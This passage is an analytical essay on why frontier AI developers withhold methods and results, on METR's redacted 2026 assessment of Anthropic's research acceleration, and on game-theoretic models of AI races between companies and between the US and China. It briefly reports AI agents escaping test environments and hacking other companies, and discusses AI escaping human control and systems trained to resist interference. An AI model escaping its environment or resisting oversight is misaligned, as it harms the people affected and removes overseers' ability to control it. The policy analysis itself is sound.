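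Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. This is a reason for caution about guessing a model's training compute from its price. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, for instance, Todd had offered an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible explanation for the jump in capability with Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor.

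Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if most of the compute goes into finding better algorithms. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent more than half of the $8.9 billion, or at least $4.45 billion, on research compute in the first half of 2026, and $140 million is around 3% of that minimum.

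It is harder to say how much of the algorithmic progress would have happened with fewer chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone. The historical record fits that assumption, but compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so the record can't show what would happen if AI researchers multiplied while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

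## Why developers withhold methods, models and results

Rivals can copy a developer's ideas more easily than its data centers. If better algorithms produced most of the recent gains in capability, as Kaplan wrote, a few documents describing them could save a competitor months of experiments. Frontier developers therefore keep many of their methods secret. That secrecy can also keep governments and the public from learning things that matter for safety.

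### What developers hide, and from whom

Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads the benefit at very little cost, as *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out. But the developer that paid for the experiments loses its advantage. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) gives an early sign that this norm was weakening. OpenAI decided not to publish the source code of its GPT-3 model to prevent malicious use, which also kept the code from competitors.

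Regulators can often test whether a model is dangerous without knowing how its developer trained it. They need to know more about the methods to judge how quickly the next models will improve.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can charge for access, cut off people who misuse the model and stop competitors from building directly on it. Outside researchers then can't study the model's internal workings unless the developer lets them.

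Rivals can learn even less from an unreleased model, and anyone who judges a developer's progress by its launches will miss it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a pattern of one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Adding its latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the data no longer fit that pattern.

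Rivals can learn where to look from a developer's test results and other measurements, even if the method itself stays secret. If a developer revealed that most of its gains came from one stage of training, competitors would move their experiments to that stage. The same measurements would show regulators and the public how close a model was to a dangerous capability. A developer that withholds them also has more freedom to interpret its own safety rules.

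Developers have a much weaker competitive reason to hide incidents, because a description of an accident rarely helps anyone build a better model. Hiding incidents mostly helps them avoid lawsuits, lost customers and attention from politicians. In August 2026, for example, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Developers can have a good reason to delay disclosure briefly, since details of a security hole help attackers until someone fixes it. But outsiders can't judge whether a delay was justified if they never hear about the incident.

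Developers do disclose some embarrassing things voluntarily. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and had trained a production model directly on misaligned behavior. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for revealing problems it didn't have to, on the assumption that it hadn't left out the worst ones.

### Reasons to disclose

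Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation among colleagues and future employers. Bostrom suspects that this motive is strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to let them publish, and it also gets scientific credit. Publishing doesn't give away the company's whole advantage, because copying a published idea still takes time and effort. The company may also profit from something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a software firm that gives away its program and sells technical support for it.

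Investors want evidence that a developer is ahead. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic published its figures on how much code Claude writes only days after filing to go public, and that nobody had audited them. One was Claude's 76% success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Such figures impress investors and customers without revealing how a competitor could match them.

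A company that sells shares to the public must also warn buyers about risks. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Leaving out a known risk could expose the company to shareholder lawsuits, so going public may lead a company to disclose information it would have withheld if it were private.

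Showing strength can also discourage rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model of a race in which followers work harder when they don't know how far the leader has got than when they know they are behind. A developer with a large lead might therefore want to announce it. If the lead is small, announcing it could persuade rivals that they can still win.

On the whole, these incentives favor publishing results and hiding methods. But a result can be hard to interpret without the method. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research had to guess what the figure meant. One possible meaning was that the AI helped as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each actual hour, including meetings and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

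### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator could settle such questions if the developer let it see the evidence. Anthropic tried this, and METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and a review of the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access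 than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR knew when most of Anthropic's employees could start using each unreleased model, so it could put internal and public models on the same timeline. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

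Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes further gains harder to measure.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025, but were confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers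 described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

METR could publish those conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential material could speed up its competitors.

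A table in the assessment separates the important evidence that METR could discuss from the evidence it couldn't. The redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of them hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. A competitor could use estimates of algorithmic progress to see how much there was to gain from better methods, and a list of bottlenecks to see which problems were worth solving first.

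The same evidence matters for predicting an intelligence explosion, because published data can barely measure the bottlenecks that determine whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stall automated research. METR saw no obstacle that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but readers can't check its analysis. They also can't use the redacted estimates to test Tadepalli's argument that extra research compute explains more of the speedup than METR thought. Publishing everything would have let more people try to interpret the evidence, though it might not have settled either question, because METR says much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations.

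Redactions don't always matter this much. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions.

### How far to trust the evaluator

Readers can't check the evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's independence. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Any evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to soften its criticism.

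METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions framed the issue. The report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

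An evaluator also can't check what a developer decides not to show it. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR therefore hasn't confirmed the figure Anthropic published in September, that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute.

Comparing the public and private versions of the August risk report suggests that competition isn't the only reason for withholding a measurement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from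 the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because a doubling was one of the conditions for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains, overall progress must be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

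The public wording accurately described Anthropic's central estimate. But a rival would have learned almost nothing about how to train a model from "roughly two". Fear of helping competitors is therefore a poor explanation for this choice of words, though it is a good one for redacting a list of bottlenecks.

### What outsiders learned, and what they asked for

Even the redacted assessment changed informed people's minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had studied the speed of AI progress for years at the AI Futures Project, but still found the result very unexpected (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the member of their group who expected the fastest progress had given AI a 50% chance of fully replacing the best human AI researchers before 2029. After the assessment, all of them thought this would probably happen during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Davidson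 wrote that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realized (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Mowshowitz was less surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar claims.

Experts who follow the field full-time can misjudge the pace this badly, so legislators probably can too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British operations, refused in a reply on December 4. She wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

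Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. A leak from Parliament would help rivals as much as publication would, but sharing a confidential copy is less risky than publishing, and Anthropic had already accepted a similar risk when it showed the material to METR. Mowshowitz has urged the United States Congress to subpoena the full assessment, which would take the decision away from Anthropic.

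### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's August risk report described two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely, inside the company or outside. Model 2 was more capable, and Anthropic reserved it for internal use. It scored only 1.5 points above its predecessors on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

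These scores suggest that Model 2 was especially good at AI research. If so, Anthropic had more to gain from using it than from selling it, and rivals could have used it for their own research. A developer worried about an intelligence explosion might also withhold such a model for safety reasons, because releasing it would speed up everyone's research. Either motive could lead to the same decision, so the decision doesn't show which one mattered more.

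The same problem arises with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April only to selected organizations. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and wanted these organizations to secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, so the danger was not just an excuse. But the restriction also kept most rivals from training on the model's answers.

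In June, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to keep that level of capability from competitors, it would probably have waited longer than two months. The new safeguards are more consistent with its stated worry about hacking. But Anthropic was using Model 2 internally by mid-July, so it could release the older class of model and still have something better for its own research.

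### Does hiding capabilities calm the race?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risks when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, which seems to favor secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this result depends on two extreme assumptions: that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

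In their own model, two teams again trade safety against performance, but a higher score only improves a team's chance of winning. A parameter m, called decisiveness, controls by how much. A standard formula of this kind gives a team that is ahead by D points a chance of winning of

1/(1 + exp(−mD))

As m becomes very large, the slightest lead guarantees victory, as in the original model. When m is small, luck matters more, for example because someone else may find a better algorithm first.

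To see why decisiveness matters, suppose two teams know that they are equally capable. Enmity is 1, so a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and both teams choose the same level of safety s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, because m/4 is the slope of the formula when the scores are level. A win is worth s, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by mεs/4. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its system is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = 2/m.

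| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety chosen by evenly matched teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.02 |

With m = 4, evenly matched teams face a 50% chance of disaster. If one team is publicly half a point ahead in capability, the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.72 for the leader and 0.38 for the follower, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With a one-point gap, the leader takes complete care and the chance falls to 15%. The follower takes more risks as it falls further behind, but it is also less likely to win.

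Publishing capabilities therefore leads teams that find out they are far apart to compete less, and teams that find out they are close to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. When the race is highly decisive, public information is more dangerous than private, because the added risk from close contests outweighs the benefit elsewhere. As decisiveness falls, public information becomes the safer of the two, because most teams invest more in safety when they know the gap between them. Teams that know only their own capability can't tell whether the race is close, so they keep taking risks. Under most conditions, a more decisive race is at least as dangerous as a less decisive one, whatever the teams know.

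An intelligence explosion could make the race more decisive because a small lead would grow, and that would strengthen the case for hiding capabilities. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that software leads rarely turn into dominance, the race is less decisive and publication is more likely to help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's system can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know about each other, because losers tend to be less capable teams that took less care, and because each team can leave part of the work of preventing a disaster to the other. They compare this shared work to cutting carbon emissions, where everyone benefits from everyone else's effort. The assumption that a loser can cause a disaster fits AI well, because a developer in second place can still release a dangerous model or lose control of one.

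The model has only two teams, which choose their level of safety once and can't decide whether to reveal anything. It also assumes that a team without information about its rival at least knows the range of possibilities, whereas a real developer may simply assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The scientists found the danger improbable but stayed worried until after the first test. The project went ahead partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. Better information might not have been enough to slow it, though, since it kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose.

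### Openness in the short, medium and long term

Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are. Openness about methods also makes rivals more capable, and Bostrom's analysis covers both effects. He uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as is practical.

He expected openness to spread existing techniques only slightly faster in the short term, because so much was already public. That was broadly true in 2017, but the leading developers now keep much more to themselves, so a sudden return to openness would probably have a far larger effect.

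Over the medium term, openness also changes how much research people do. If every developer had to publish everything, each would find it harder to profit from new ideas and might spend less on finding them. But researchers would waste less time repeating each other's work. Bostrom didn't think anyone could say in general which effect was larger. If a single developer chose to become more open, progress would more plausibly speed up, because the others would keep their incentives to invest. He expected faster progress to be good for society in these periods, mainly because of its economic benefits.

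Bostrom is more pessimistic about openness in the long term. Around the time developers build very advanced AI, openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together. A developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slows it down or reduces performance. In the race model with public information, the leader's care is proportional to its lead, so the leader becomes less careful as rivals catch up. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. Bostrom therefore thinks the value of openness may depend on whether we care mainly about people alive today, who gain from faster progress, or count all future generations equally.

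Openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals seems good to him either way. He also favors letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. METR's visit to Anthropic was a partial version of this, because METR couldn't show the public most of what it saw.

### Hiding methods while showing capabilities

Bostrom's distinction suggests that developers should keep their methods secret but reveal how capable their models are and what has gone wrong with them. Keeping methods secret slows copying, which gives a leader time it could use for more tests. Hiding incidents has no such benefit, except for the short time it takes to fix a security hole, and it leaves other developers exposed to the same fault.

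Capabilities are the difficult case for disclosure because detailed measurements reveal something about methods. Publishing an estimate of total progress is fairly harmless, but rivals could use a breakdown by stage of training to decide what to work on. Developers could publish coarser data, such as loss curves from their training runs, but no one has shown how much competitors could learn even from those.

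Publishing later is another compromise. After several months, a method is less useful to competitors, especially if progress is accelerating, but a warning is also less useful to regulators. Anthropic's August risk report covered models in use on July 15. Mowshowitz says that delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If each generation of models helps build the next within weeks, the public might not learn that a model was dangerous until its successor had replaced it. Disclosure laws still let developers decide much of this timing.

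Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown, because each side has to believe what the others say about their progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues review research on arms races which suggests that countries that look weak tend to build up their forces in private to bargain better. Countries may prefer to hide their capabilities even when this makes war more likely. A developer negotiating a slowdown could also hide its strength or weakness to get better terms. If its rivals then overestimated its progress, they might keep racing to close a gap that didn't exist.

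## How rivalry between the United States and China adds pressure

If AI companies in the same country all want to slow down, they can ask their government to make rules that bind all of them. The American and Chinese governments have no such authority above them. If one breaks an agreement, the other can protest, retaliate or fight, but it can't ask a higher authority to enforce the agreement.

States also have more to lose. A company that loses a race may go bankrupt, but its staff keep their legal rights and can find other jobs. A state whose rival gains a decisive advantage could lose its independence, possibly for good. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates how this fear can outweigh a danger to everyone. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would lead to a fatal loss of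 control. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad as a fatal loss of control, whether or not China keeps control. If building it first would remove the Chinese threat, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

A country that only wants to defend itself can still frighten other countries, because what it does for protection may look like preparation for an attack, especially if the same equipment serves both purposes. For example, a data center that runs AI for hospitals can also run cyberattacks. The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed this "security dilemma" in 1978.

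### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

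Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's was in the Gulf War, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by locating its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles.

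Aschenbrenner also thinks the United States could lose its lead. In 2024 he saw a good chance that China would make adequate AI chips in large numbers within a few years. China could also build power stations faster, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. And it could steal American algorithms. He fears that if a dictator got superintelligence first, the regime might last forever, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

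Aschenbrenner argues that a developer with a lead can use it to improve safety. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a developer may need to stop for six months to make sure it can trust its systems, or move much of its compute to safety research. It could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. The leading country could also get others to accept safety rules. He models this on nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint on weapons. He considers a treaty between equals fanciful because, once the American and Chinese governments took superintelligence seriously, each would fear that the other was about to break out and leave it permanently behind.

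The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, since a leader in that model can take more care when its lead is larger. But a real government would also have to want to use its lead for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out that the Trump administration had declared global AI dominance a goal and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack before the United States builds superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable harm. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 suggests that developers will sometimes give up part of a lead, but it lasted weeks and came just after a serious breach at the company.

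### When restraint becomes the best reply to restraint

The argument "If we don't build it, they will" treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is in fact a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.

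Two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risk. Neither knows the other's choice. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of losing control, of new weapons or of war.

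If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, restraint is the best reply to restraint.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 2. The table shows the payoffs for c = 1 and c = 3, with country 1's payoff first.

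| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **c = 1: country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **c = 1: country 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **c = 3: country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **c = 3: country 1 accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

With c = 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. With c = 3, it does better by being careful if its rival is careful (a payoff of 6 rather than 5) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (3 rather than 1). Game theorists call the second case a coordination game, and more specifically a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

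Reducing the advantage of coming first has the same effect as increasing the risk. If c stays at 1 but coming second is worth 7 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating falls to 0.75 and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Doubts about whether a lead would bring a decisive advantage therefore matter as much as fears of losing control.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the numbers, and acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose one thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3. The first will accelerate regardless, and the second, if it knows this, will accelerate too. Convincing only one government of the danger would then change nothing. They also assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If it added more than 2 in the example, holding back would be better even if the rival raced. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial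 General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds catastrophic risks that accumulate and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

In a version with many rounds, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. Until then, the countries earn an income that depends on their choices. If c = 1, each country has to stick to one pace, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, care must earn 1 more, and at 80%, 4 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Countries that can see each other's choices may do better by agreeing to be careful until one of them accelerates, but this works only if they can detect a violation and AGI is probably still many rounds away.

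To the three sets of payoffs discussed earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a fourth, which completes their argument.

| What changes | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

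In the last row, restraint is clearly the best reply to restraint because its payoff is 5 rather than 3. The payoff for mutual restraint is higher in this row on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation can limit the dangers of AI, and that cooperation may also make war less likely. The numbers rank preferences and are not estimates, so someone who expects little from cooperation could reasonably use the third row instead.

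Making a two-sided race look worse, as in the second row, does not remove the temptation to race alone. A government that expects its rival to hold back still compares a payoff of 4 for racing with 3 for holding back. The risk of losing control gives it a reason to hold back only if it would run that risk even when racing alone. The risk of war gives it a reason to hold back only if its rival might attack a country that raced alone.

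### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing alone would face both risks. For the sake of argument, they accept advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If so, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centers or chip factories before the United States finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. China might not realize what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its project, but construction, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or China might believe it could still win, which would mean a close race with no spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the American lead disappears,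 and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control more likely. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which is the hardest kind to control. Losing control would also be as dangerous as possible, because a system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its developers.

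Finally, a single company, official or agency might control the system, and would then have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that advocates of racing want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman express this as a payoff of 10 for each country if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The chance must be more than one in three with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, and more than two in three in the RAND example with c = 3. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That is true if racing is as bad as they think, but a government that rated the dangers lower would want much better proof that its rival was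 holding back.

Their argument shows that advocates can't easily have a lead that is both decisive and peaceful. But a rival may be less willing to attack than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think a visible intelligence explosion could change this, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, and the United States has less to gain from a lead.

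War could start without a deliberate decision to stop a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster warfare will tempt governments to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. The paper's title names war as one of three dangers, along with the United States racing and losing, and AI escaping everyone's control. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper develops their earlier case rather than independently supporting it.

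### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, proposes another way to prevent a race. The proposal is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each state would threaten to derail any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. It could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. If every state believed the threat, none would gain by trying to build superintelligence.

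The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If sabotage had an even chance of working, and would leave the racer with only 1 if it did, racing alone would be worth 2.5 on average. Each rival would then do better to hold back as long as the other did, even if neither trusted the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time for safety research, but they see several ways it could fail. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a large effect, and a well-funded AI project could use its own models to find and fix weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model in a particular data center might fire on it. The threat also can't deter leaders who don't know how seriously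 their rivals take superintelligence. Better chips and algorithms would also keep spreading, until someone could build superintelligence without a large data center to attack.

The threat of sabotage could even make AI harder to control. States might train their models to outwit enemies and resist interference, which would favor systems that seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely overall, because an open race would be dangerous too. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that such deterrence would work in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

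An intelligence explosion driven by software would make deterrence especially hard to time. It could happen in existing data centers, so a rival looking for new construction might see nothing unusual. By the time the rival was sure of what was happening, it might be too late to attack.

Karl Mueller of RAND, who co-wrote another critique of the sabotage proposal, prefers to prepare for the possibility that a rival gets ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the RAND model, these measures would raise B, the value of coming second, and so reduce the temptation to accelerate, although they would neither win the race nor slow it down.

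### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China clearly competes with the United States in AI, but the case for racing depends on the stronger claim that China is trying, or soon will try, to build superintelligence first in order to dominate its rivals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, examined this claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no evidence for it in China's public statements, its known investments or the way it concentrates its resources. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

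Americans have promoted the idea of a race with China. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. OpenAI has argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in a race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information, and stood to gain from international rivalry, exaggerated foreign threats. OpenAI's interest in looser rules is a reason to check its claims about China, but it doesn't make them false.

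China's stated policy emphasizes using AI. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. But Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

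Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count open-weight models, low government investment in frontier systems and the free movement of researchers between countries as signs that no race to AGI was under way in 2025. A government that expected a model to bring it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let a company publish its weights, yet Moonshot AI published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, in November 2026.

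But releasing models openly also makes commercial sense for a company that is behind, because it attracts users who might otherwise choose an American product. A Chinese company that took the lead might stop, either by choice or on its government's orders. Open releases are therefore good evidence about how China treats its current models, but weak evidence about what it would do on the verge of superintelligence.

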